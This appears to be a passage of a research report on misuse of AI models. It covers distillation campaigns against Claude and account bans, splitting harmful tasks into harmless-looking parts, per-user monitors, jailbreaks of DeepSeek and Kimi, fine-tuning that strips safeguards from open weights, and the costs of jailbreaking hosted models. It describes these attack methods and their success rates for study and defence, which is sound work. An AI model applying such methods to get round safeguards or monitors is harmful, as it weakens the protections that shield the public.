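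Anthropic detected the campaign by MiniMax, the largest of the three, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours. Anthropic does not say how long any of the campaigns ran before it noticed them, or how soon afterward it banned the accounts.

By September Anthropic had identified campaigns by seven Chinese companies, including all three from February. It gives totals for five of them.

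| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no total |
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu | not named | over 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
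| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |

Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, enough to pass the combined February total in under six days. DeepSeek collected about 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks of July as Anthropic had counted in DeepSeek's entire earlier campaign. Better detection may explain part of the growth, but the February bans did not deter these companies.

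These accusations come from Anthropic, a competitor that also argues for tighter limits on chip exports to China. Anthropic bases them on technical evidence such as request metadata, and says other companies saw some of the same actors on their platforms. TechInformed noted in February that none of the three accused companies had responded publicly.

A ban also cannot recall answers that someone has already copied, just as a developer cannot recall released weights. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used the copied answers to train three generations of its Qwen models, and Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a model trained this way.

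### What a ban costs the attacker

Alibaba had two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which held nearly 5,000, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second.

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily. The block led investigators to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned all the linked accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the traffic, but this smaller operator was also back within days.

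The classifier had a more lasting effect on the platform than the ban. After returning, the developer changed the service so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to other companies' more permissive models. Zhipu also switched models after Claude Fable 5's safeguards spoiled its attempt to copy the model's hacking skills. It gave up on Fable and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model because its staff judged their safeguards weaker. Since both attackers moved to other models, the safeguards protected the public less than they protected Fable.

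The formula L / (S + L) also applies to accounts, if L is how long an account works before a ban and S is how long the attacker takes to replace it. If accounts last 30 days and a replacement takes 3, the attacker has access 91% of the time. Doubling the replacement time lowers this only to 83%, while banning accounts after 3 days instead of 30 lowers it to 50%. If the attacker has a stock of spare accounts, S is close to zero and even quick bans achieve little unless the provider also finds the spares.

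Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and ban them together. It can also demand proof of identity from accounts that show signs of abuse. OpenAI took a similar approach to a scam operation in Cambodia, banning the accounts and blocking new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

It is hard to tell how often banned users return, because companies seldom publish the numbers. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to an attempt to copy its model. But in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), OpenAI reports banning two groups of accounts without giving the size of either. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) mentions a propaganda operation, probably Russian, that returned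 after earlier action against it. In one of Anthropic's cases, a man in Bangladesh produced fake news through 29 accounts, so even people working alone can replace banned accounts.

Some attackers don't risk an account of their own. For a month, one political hacker used only API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. Blocking a stolen key stops the thief, but it also interrupts service for the customer who owns it.

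Bans look more useful as part of an investigation than as a penalty. The provider can share what it learns from the activity that led to a ban. Anthropic found an operation in Kenya after OpenAI tipped it off about users who had returned to ChatGPT, and a Russian one in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside investigators. Such tips matter because a ban by one company can send attackers to another. Attackers may also use different companies' models at different stages of their work, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out.

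Logs can also expose parts of an operation that nobody else would see. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) describes Russian operators who mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior about a fake research centre in Latin America. The evidence suggested to OpenAI that the centre's local employees did not know whom they worked for. However, OpenAI discovered the operation late. It was the first the company had disrupted to reach the fifth of six levels on a common scale of influence.

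### Tasks split into harmless parts

Monitoring works best against attackers who send many similar requests. It is much harder to recognise someone who asks for help with a few small tasks, each innocent on its own, that add up to something dangerous. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how much such an attacker gains and how well a provider can detect the misuse.

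They assume that the attacker has two models. One is a weak open-weight model that will answer anything but knows too little. The other is a strong hosted model that knows enough but refuses harmful requests. The attacker uses the weak model to break the task into harmless-looking questions, puts these to the strong model, and has the weak model combine the answers. The gain, which the team calls misuse uplift, is

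Δ = r(attack) − r(weak)

where r(attack) is the share of harmful tasks the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and r(weak) is the share the weak model completes alone.

Most existing tests were unsuitable because either a weak model could pass them or a strong one would answer them without refusing. The team had a language model write 4,800 new questions, then kept those that cautious models refused, weak models usually got wrong, and several capable models agreed on the answer to. Only 50 biology questions met these criteria, along with some on hacking. The weak model did little better on them than random guessing.

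The table gives the percentage of the biology questions that an attacker answered correctly using at most twelve calls to the strong model per question. The jailbreak column shows the best of four methods.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Task split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
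| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting helped most against GPT-5, the model that best resisted jailbreaks. Patches make jailbreaks harder to find but do little against attackers who don't need them, so splitting may become more attractive as providers improve their filters.

The test is very different from a real weapons project. The questions are multiple choice, so guessing earns some points, and the answer key comes from agreement between models. With only 50 questions, a gap of a few percentage points means little. But Anthropic has seen the same weakness in practice. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but its safeguards were less effective when the developer split the work into smaller pieces.

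Brown and colleagues then measured how often a detector gives a harmful prompt a higher danger score than a harmless one, where guessing would score 50%. A standard safety classifier scored 71% for jailbreaks and 60% for the parts of split tasks. After training on examples of both, it scored 89% and 76%.

A provider can identify malicious users better by looking at each user's history. The team built a monitor that keeps up to 30 of a user's most suspicious prompts and judges them together. With a larger model as the judge, it ranked a malicious user above an honest one 86% of the time, compared with 71% when the same model judged prompts one at a time. Attackers who adapted to the monitor could still cause many more false alarms. The method also depends on the provider being able to link all of a person's requests to that person, which the copying campaigns show is often difficult.

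Even 86% is too low for automatic bans. Suppose a service has a million users, including 100 attackers, and the danger scores of honest users and attackers follow bell curves of equal width. If the provider sets the monitor to flag 1% of honest users, it will flag about 10,000 of them and about 21 of the attackers, and someone will have to review the flagged accounts to tell them apart.

In practice, investigators can use more than the text of the prompts. Anthropic connected DeepSeek's accounts partly through shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and the speed of the 2025 espionage group's requests was another warning sign. Such evidence is strongest for large operations and weakest for one person asking a few questions. Brown and colleagues mention the man who set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 after asking ChatGPT several questions, including whether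 fireworks were legal in Arizona.

### The privacy cost

In the example above, if an investigator read the conversations of everyone flagged, almost all of them would be the private conversations of honest people. A provider can reduce this by having software read the conversations first, but it still has to store them, as Anthropic did for Fable 5's business customers. Customers that insist on no storage protect their secrets, but the provider then loses much of the evidence that connects one request with another.

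Some of the people whose data Anthropic saw had never chosen to use Claude. Anthropic reports that Moonshot secretly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. Anthropic received almost 300,000 such requests in ten days. One engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company unknowingly sent Anthropic internal code and working passwords. Conversations that Xiaomi forwarded contained the names and contact details of hundreds of people. Moonshot and Xiaomi were responsible for forwarding the data, but Anthropic's investigators could study it only because Anthropic keeps records. Anthropic then publicly described some of these users' activities without naming them.

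Governments can also obtain stored conversations. Anthropic publishes reports twice a year on government requests for data. Officials can request logs that a company keeps to catch attackers and use them for other purposes. Identity checks increase the risk by attaching a real name to what a person has written.

Investigators can also misjudge people. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists in its biology cases because they are working researchers, it does not claim that they meant harm, and naming them could put them in danger. The same experiments can be used to develop a vaccine or a weapon, and investigators often can't tell from conversation logs which one a scientist has in mind.

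### When the attacker runs the model

None of this monitoring covers people who run an open-weight model on their own computers, which fully protects the privacy of both honest users and attackers.

A consultant used Claude to design a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system uses a model on local machines to write reports on individual phone owners. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which ended Claude's help with the design but left the system running.

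Some governments may prefer local models from the start. OpenAI reports that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises running Chinese open-weight models on local machines. OpenAI could not explain why the operators it banned in June 2026 had used ChatGPT instead. Threat reports from hosted providers probably undercount misuse, because they cover only attackers who used a monitored service.

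Local use can still leave traces with others. A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers may keep logs of their requests. A cloud firm that rents out the hardware usually knows who paid, even if it never sees the conversations. Victims may have records of attacks on their systems.

Those records are scattered, however. If the 2025 espionage group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, each of the roughly 30 targets might have noticed suspicious traffic on its own network. But none of them could have seen that the attacks on the others belonged to the same campaign, which Anthropic could see from its logs, and no model provider could have warned them.

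## Removing safeguards from DeepSeek, Kimi and other released models

The only safeguards left in a downloaded model are those in its weights. An attacker can get past them with a jailbreak or remove them by tampering.

### Fifteen minutes with DeepSeek-V4-Pro

In May 2026 FAR.AI, a research organisation in Berkeley, tested the refusal training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model. The model refused every direct request for help with terrorism, cyberattacks, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, *Security Stress Test*, 2026). The researchers then tried three jailbreaks that took little skill.

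| Jailbreak | What the attacker has to control | Attacker's time | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already public, made for the previous model | The user's message | about 15 minutes | 100% |
| Testers' own | The message and the system prompt | about 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Testers' own | Both of these and a further API feature | about 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The success rate was at least 98% in every subject. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so its answers were detailed as well as compliant.

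The 15-minute jailbreak, which someone had shared on social media for use on DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged on V4-Pro. By contrast, 0DIN found that fewer known jailbreaks worked on each successive Claude model.

Struppek and colleagues present the result as a risk of open weights, but they ran all their tests through DeepSeek's official API, where the company could have added a filter. A fixed, public piece of text is about the easiest attack to block, and even filters based on simple text patterns worked well against familiar attacks in the 2024 rapid-response experiment. Hosting a model lets a company patch its safeguards, but DeepSeek had not done so against this jailbreak.

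A company that publishes its weights may have less reason to filter its own API, since a user it blocks can use the same model unfiltered elsewhere. But many people lack the hardware to run a large model or the patience to find another host, so a filter would still stop some.

### Moonshot's cut to Kimi's hacking skills

FAR.AI got a similar result in November with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests. When they added the same few lines of text to each request, it complied with up to 99.4%, in every subject they tested. A customer who tried only plain requests would have thought both Kimi and DeepSeek very safe.

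Moonshot had also tried a safeguard that does not depend on refusals. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company introduced K3.1 Pro on 24 October and announced that it had reduced the model's offensive hacking abilities. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut hacking data before releasing the weights. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, found it unusual for a launch announcement to explain so frankly how a company measured and then lowered a model's ability to write working exploits.

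At launch, K3.1 Pro was available only through Moonshot's apps and API, and the company promised to release the weights within eleven days, by 4 November. Until the release, outsiders could not check Moonshot's figures by testing the weights, but Moonshot could still change every copy of the model. FAR.AI published its jailbreak on 9 November, which was at least five days too late to influence the released version if Moonshot kept to its schedule.

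FAR.AI's 99.4% measures how often the model helps, not how well, so it does not show whether the cut in hacking ability worked. A jailbroken model may agree to write an exploit and then write a bad one. Limited skill seems to have been the more effective barrier in the previous model, Kimi K3. An evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published by NIST, the US standards agency, found that K3's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. But in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

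The cut may not last once people have the weights. K3.1 Pro has the same base model as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, so fine-tuning may bring out much of what the base model learned about hacking. Moonshot's change also doesn't affect copies of K3.

### Nine attacks on 21 models

Studies of tampering have used such different attacks and scores that their results are hard to compare. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common test. The team, which includes FAR.AI staff, applied it to 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to 8 billion weights each. Five were versions of one Llama model that other researchers had hardened against attack.

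The team ran nine attacks on each model. Two simulate a customer who accidentally damages a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on harmless data. Six fine-tune the model on various kinds of harmful data, and one interferes with its internal activity while it runs. For each combination of model and attack, the team tried 40 sets of training options and kept the most harmful result, much as a determined attacker would.

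An automated grader scored the answers from 0 to 1 on StrongREJECT, a scale that rates answers to harmful requests higher if they are compliant, specific and convincing. The tampered model also had to keep at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, an exam covering many subjects. Without that rule, the version of Qwen3-8B with the highest harm score complied with harmful requests but got only 18% on the exam, down from 59%, so it would not be much use to a criminal.

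All 21 models had a worst-case harm score above 0.74 while meeting the exam rule. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Larger models were no more resistant in a smaller trial, where fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples brought a Llama model with 70 billion weights to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion version. Kimi K3.1 Pro is far larger, at roughly 3 trillion weights, and takes much more hardware to modify, but these results give no evidence that size alone makes refusals harder to remove.

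Even fine-tuning on harmless data raised the harm scores, and the models lost very little ability. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own documents can therefore accidentally weaken the safeguards and may never notice.

Of the five hardened models, the one protected by TAR, a method that trains a model against simulated tampering, held up best. TAR lowered the worst-case harm score by 0.12. But the TAR model scored about 18% on the exam before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. It often failed to answer in the required format, but allowing for this raised its score only to 24%. Another method, CRL, preserved the model's ability and reduced accidental damage, with an average harm score of 0.26 instead of 0.35. Under deliberate attack, the CRL and undefended models both averaged 0.85.

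Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to three models. None resisted all the attacks while keeping the model useful. They then tuned two of the defences against a weak attack, with at most 64 training steps (updates to the weights) and only 2% harmful data. One of them, Booster, cut the harm score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, however, the harm score was still 0.82 or higher for every version of both defences. Defences like these may stop a weak attack or accidental removal of safeguards, but an attacker can overcome them by training harder.

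### The price of one altered copy

Removing safeguards from released models has been cheap for years. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an early experiment that removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat, a model with 70 billion weights, for under $200 in computing costs. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI later did the same to its own gpt-oss, bringing refusals close to zero while preserving the model's benchmark scores.

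The low price of tampering matters because the model loses so little ability. For $200, an attacker gets a capable model without the refusals that the developer added at the end. Developing such a model can cost many millions of dollars, which few people could afford. Jailbreaks of hosted models often leave the attacker with a less capable model. Two attacks, for example, made Claude Opus 4 much worse at science questions.

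The attacker can also share the result. If one person spends $200 on removing a model's refusals and 1,000 people download the altered copy, the cost is 20 cents each. A defence that made tampering 20 times as expensive would raise the first person's cost to $4,000, but the cost per user to only $4. A static safeguard therefore has to deter the most determined person willing to share, not just make tampering too expensive for the average criminal.

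A provider can block a widely shared jailbreak for a hosted model, and finding one can cost far more than it does for a released model. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

### Defences that last until the attacker keeps going

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make refusals survive fine-tuning. In a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, Casper and colleagues noted that researchers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. When other researchers attacked them, the best defences lasted several hundred steps.

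One reason for the gap is that small changes to a test can reverse its result. When Qi and colleagues changed details such as the random seed, the training schedule or the fine-tuning data, the published conclusions about TAR and another defence, RepNoise, no longer held. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) describes that work and then examines what happens if the attacker simply trains for longer.

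Fifteen defences against harmful training use one of two strategies. Most are meant to make the training ineffective, so that the model keeps refusing harmful requests. The others let the training succeed but are meant to destroy the model's general abilities in the process, which leaves the attacker with a compliant but useless model. All fifteen are designed for an attacker with some limit, such as one who makes only small changes to the weights or stops after a few training steps, but a real attacker doesn't have to stay within that limit once the weights are public.

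Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defences to four models and fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples, going through the set three times. They repeated this at three learning rates, which control how far each step changes the weights. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful after fine-tuning than at release. This count includes even tiny increases, but the average increase was 0.37 on the StrongREJECT scale. On one Llama model at the highest learning rate, all six defended versions ended with scores within 0.013 of the undefended version's.

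One exception was a defence called VAA, which kept harm low throughout on one of the four models but not on the others. In several other runs, the model became more harmful only as it lost general ability, which is at least a partial success for the defender.

A newer method, PATCHER, prepares models for longer attacks. Despite its name, it cannot patch a model after release. The developer simulates a long attack, records how it changed the weights, and then trains the model to answer safely even with that change added. The developer reuses the recorded change for many training steps because simulating a new attack each time would take too much computation.

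In *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), the main tests used a small model with 1.5 billion weights. After tampering, the model with ordinary safety training complied with 56% of one set of harmful requests, compared with 18% for the model trained with PATCHER, the paper's defence. This large improvement depended on the attacker's data, and with a different fine-tuning dataset the figures were 76% and 71%. The method's mathematics also has the weakness that Zloczower and colleagues describe, because the possible error in the defence's training signal grows with the number of steps the real attack runs beyond the simulated one.

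In the same tests, the small model with TAR complied with 91% of the requests after tampering, which was much worse than the model with ordinary safety training. By contrast, Hossain and colleagues had found TAR the most resistant of the hardened models they tested, though the size of its advantage depended on the grader. With a second automated grader, TAR's average harm score under deliberate attack was 0.41, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. This evidence doesn't make clear whether TAR is worth using for a publisher, only that it is likely to reduce the model's ability.

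These defences also assume that the attacker will fine-tune the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests two simple attacks that involve no training. The table shows how often a Llama model with 8 billion weights complied with one set of harmful requests before and after the stronger attack.

| Defence | Before the attack | After the attack |
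|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13% | 85% |
| SEAM | 2% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 26% |

Kuo and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of up to 96 variations worked on a request, which favours the attacker. But ten variations they chose in advance achieved 85% of the full success rate on average. TAR again gave real protection, though far from enough for a model with dangerous knowledge. Their own addition to such defences lowered success rates by 10% to 20%. Like Kim, Kuo and colleagues trace the weakness to harmful knowledge that stays in the model.

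### Knowledge that the model never learned

Filtering the training data avoids this problem, because the attacker has to teach the model what it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the filtering experiment that Kim summarised, reports the strongest resistance of any defence described here. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as many as models with the best defences added after training.

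*Deep Ignorance* also concedes that this is not very much. Anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more. A rough calculation shows how little the computing costs. By a common rule of thumb, training takes 6 operations per weight per token. For the experiment's 6.9 billion weights and 300 million tokens, that gives

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 operations

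An Nvidia H100 chip working at about 40% of its top speed does roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The whole attack would therefore take eight to nine hours on one chip and cost about $26 if the chip rents for $3 an hour.

The data is the expensive part. *Deep Ignorance* estimates that collecting enough good material on a dangerous subject could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take significant expert input. This is a more useful barrier than computing cost, because someone with the expertise to choose the material probably needs the model's help less. The price would fall if another AI model could help gather or write the material.

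More recent work tries to make it harder to teach a model knowledge that was filtered out of its training data. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical text from a training set, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed text for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. To test the method, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it could predict such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

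| Weights in the model | Tokens needed after filtering alone | Tokens needed after filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 390,000 | 3 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 470,000 | 4 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 2.09 million | 20 |

The advantage grew with model size, which is encouraging because the models people worry about are much larger. However, four small models are weak evidence of what would happen at a thousand times the size, and Glarou and Jaggi used slightly different settings for the largest of the four. The side effects were modest. In the largest model, the error on medical questions rose about seven times as much as the error on biology questions, even though the subjects overlap.

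The barrier is still tiny in absolute terms. By the same rule of thumb, 2.09 million tokens take about half a minute of chip time on the largest model, and they amount to only about 0.01% of the text used in its original training.

Filtering alone looks far weaker here than in *Deep Ignorance* (100,000 tokens against 300 million), but the two experiments measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when a model could predict medical text well, which it can probably do largely by learning the vocabulary and style of medical papers. *Deep Ignorance* used questions about specific dangerous knowledge, which a model can't answer by imitating style. When Glarou and Jaggi tested medical questions after a longer attack, the suppressed models still scored lower than those with ordinary filtering, which means better protection. But they no longer had an advantage over models trained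 with individual medical words and word fragments filtered out, so careful filtering may achieve much of the same protection.

Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still release a good coding assistant. But knowing how to attack software overlaps much more with knowing how to write and repair it, so a developer who wants a strong coding model can remove less. This kind of filtering also doesn't prevent misuse that requires no rare knowledge, such as writing scam messages.

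For biological weapons, overcoming the best static safeguard might therefore cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars, mostly for data. That would stop most lone novices, because they would struggle to find the money or judge the quality of the data. A government or a well-funded criminal group could afford it, and if one published the retrained model, novices could use it for free.

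## The price of defeating hosted and open safeguards

The cost of breaking a hosted model's safeguards is harder to estimate, because each company has mostly described its safeguards in its own terms. For its AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four hosted models and estimated the cost of breaking each one. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) explains the method.

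### Four models and 1,500 attacks

The team gathered 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. The team adapted them because providers tend to block exact copies of widely shared prompts. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Software picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

FAR.AI tested these combinations on harmful requests in five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and hacking. It first tried each combination on 8 requests per domain. If the combination worked on at least half, FAR.AI tried it on 24 more, and if it passed again, on the full set of 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in any one domain. To count as a success, an answer had to comply, stick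 to the attacker's goal, and contain at least half the harmful details on a checklist.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | estimated above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | estimated above $14,200 |

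More than three quarters of the expert's combinations worked on Grok. The $58 figure is an average over jailbreaks that each worked in at least one domain, and the random search found none for biology on any of the four models. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, therefore slightly overstates the result when it says $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain. Grok's cheapest domain was hacking, at $24.

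The biology result suggests that xAI and Google could have protected the other domains better. The expert's combinations included 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on the newer Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains Grok 4.5 did the same or worse. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, offers an explanation in an interview summarised in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*: companies began with biology, and safeguards need about a year of repeated testing and repair before they are ready for use. Timm and colleagues likewise attribute the strength of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to more than a year of such work. The test covered only four companies, too few to separate the effect of that time from those of money or skill.

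The automated grader missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks that people identified in a sample, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. The zeros look more reliable. People also read 100 answers from each of two earlier models that were rarely jailbroken, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and after a second review they found no jailbreak that the grader had missed.

### Where the $14,200 comes from

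The $58 is what FAR.AI spent on Grok divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one, so the team also estimated what a careful attacker would spend before finding the first. This attacker tries a random combination on 8 requests. If it works on at least 4, the attacker tests it on 95 more to make sure it is reliable, and otherwise moves on to the next combination. Slightly simplified, the expected cost is

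c × (8 + 95s) × (1/u) × r

where c is the price of one request, s the share of combinations that pass the quick test, u the share that pass both tests, and r a correction for near-duplicates. If the successful combinations are all different, r is 1. If many are variants of one trick, r is higher, because the model has fewer separate weaknesses than the count suggests.

Suppose a request costs 10 cents, a tenth of combinations pass the quick test, and one in 50 passes both tests. Each combination then takes 17.5 requests on average, or $1.75, and the attacker tries 50 of them, for a total of $87.50. If r is 2, the total is $175.

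A hacking jailbreak costs $206 for Grok and $581 for Gemini by this method. An attacker who skips the quick test and checks every combination in full would pay $954 for Grok and about $6,200 for Gemini. The price of breaking Grok's hacking safeguards is $24, $206 or $954, depending on the method. The order of the models stayed the same whenever the team varied its assumptions, so the leaderboard is more useful for ranking models than for estimating what a jailbreak costs.

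For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, u is unknown because no attempt succeeded. The team instead used a statistical rule of thumb: if 1,000 random tries all fail, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate is at most about 3 in 1,000. An attacker would then need at least 333 tries on average, and the team estimates that such a search would cost $14,200.

The $14,200 estimate depends on how many attacks FAR.AI tried. If 10,000 combinations had all failed, the same rule would have given about $142,000. Grok and Gemini have the same estimate for biology, so it can't show whether Fable 5 is safer than Grok in that domain. The estimate is also an average. If 3 combinations in 1,000 did work, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one in the first 100 tries, for less than a third of the price.

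Attackers with other methods may pay much less. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to the model's replies, although they consider these especially effective against well-defended models. The UK AI Security Institute's automated search was such an attack. After months of research, its queries against Anthropic's classifiers cost only about $330. The institute's experts, who had inside information, often needed only hours to break GPT-5.6's hacking safeguards. So the $14,200 is a lower bound only for someone who searches at random with FAR.AI's toolkit.

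The estimate is too low in other respects because it leaves out the work of building the toolkit, the attacker's time and any accounts lost to bans. Gleave thinks a determined expert needs weeks to break the best-defended models. At $100 an hour, three 40-hour weeks would cost $12,000, so labour could matter as much as API fees.

Other testers have ranked these models and their successors, though not by price. In August, the security company F5 (2026) added Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 to its ranking, with Fable 5 entering at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. The newer Grok 4.7 stands third in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. If that ranking is a fair measure, xAI improved its safeguards a great deal between the two versions.

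Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers models released in November 2026 and reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For chemical weapons, the chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. On average, an attacker would need about 71 attempts for one success against Astra and about 18 against Neon. A single success is much easier to get than a universal jailbreak, so an attacker who needs only one answer could still get it from Astra despite the low rate.

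### Hosted and open models side by side

The UK AI Security Institute has compared how long its experts need to find a strong universal jailbreak for different providers, subjects and types of access. The experts jailbroke open-weight models much faster than well-defended hosted ones. But open-weight models took about as long as hosted models from less careful providers, or as well-defended models on subjects their makers had neglected.

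FAR.AI's prices fit that pattern. A jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost $58, less than the $200 budget of an early experiment that removed the refusals from Llama 2-Chat. Some hosts, like DeepSeek, leave known weaknesses open. Gleave says that one developer treats a serious universal jailbreak as a top priority, while another replied to a similar report that fixing it was "not on our roadmap".

FAR.AI left open-weight models out of the first leaderboard while it works out a fair standard for them. The table therefore combines results from different tests, and only large differences between them are informative.

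| | Well-defended hosted model | Weakly defended hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a way in | Above $14,200 with FAR.AI's toolkit; possibly far less with other methods | $58 to $278 with the same toolkit | Under $200 for one model with 70 billion weights; nothing for a copy someone else has altered |
| Expert time | Hours with inside information, weeks without | About 30 minutes | 15 minutes to a few hours |
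| Skill | High | Low, since combinations of public tricks work | Low |
| Capability kept | Nearly all in recent tests, much less in some older ones | Not measured | Nearly all, if the tampering is careful |
| Working life | Days to weeks once the provider knows, longer if secret | Until the provider decides to act | Unlimited |
| Risk of being caught | High during the search | Depends on whether anyone reads the logs | Very low on private machines |
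| Hardware | None | None | From one chip to several servers |

The 30-minute figure comes from Davies and applies to biology. For open models, Struppek and colleagues needed 15 minutes to break DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a public jailbreak. Gleave says FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one.

Hosted models have lost some of an earlier advantage, which was that jailbreaking made them less capable. The Cognitive Revolution describes an experiment at ETH Zurich in which jailbreaking a model that had learned to refuse mathematics cut its accuracy by up to 92%. Newer work at Anthropic found almost no such loss in the latest models. The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaks also produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. FAR.AI checked that answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were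 correct, so some of its cheap jailbreaks may have produced answers that sounded confident but were wrong. Even so, a provider can no longer expect a successful attacker to end up with a much weaker model.

Getting caught is less of a risk for an attacker who can replace accounts cheaply. Anthropic blocks users in China, but Gleave says everyone he knows there has a Claude account, because resellers sell them. He suggests that providers require a minimum deposit, which would make accounts more expensive to replace without forcing honest users to prove who they are. If an attacker lost 50 accounts while searching for a jailbreak, and a $100 deposit with each, the search would cost $5,000 more. That would be a far bigger obstacle than Grok's safeguards, which cost $58 to jailbreak.

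### What a day of access costs

An attack's cost per day is its price divided by the number of days it works. For illustration, a jailbreak that costs $14,000 and works for 14 days costs $1,000 a day, while tampering that costs $500 and gives the attacker a model to use for a year costs $1.37 a day, excluding hardware.

Jailbreaking the hosted model costs about 730 times as much per day of use as jailbreaking the open one. The hosted model's jailbreak costs 28 times as much and lasts about one twenty-sixth as long, so in this example patching contributes nearly as much to the gap as the difficulty of finding a jailbreak does.

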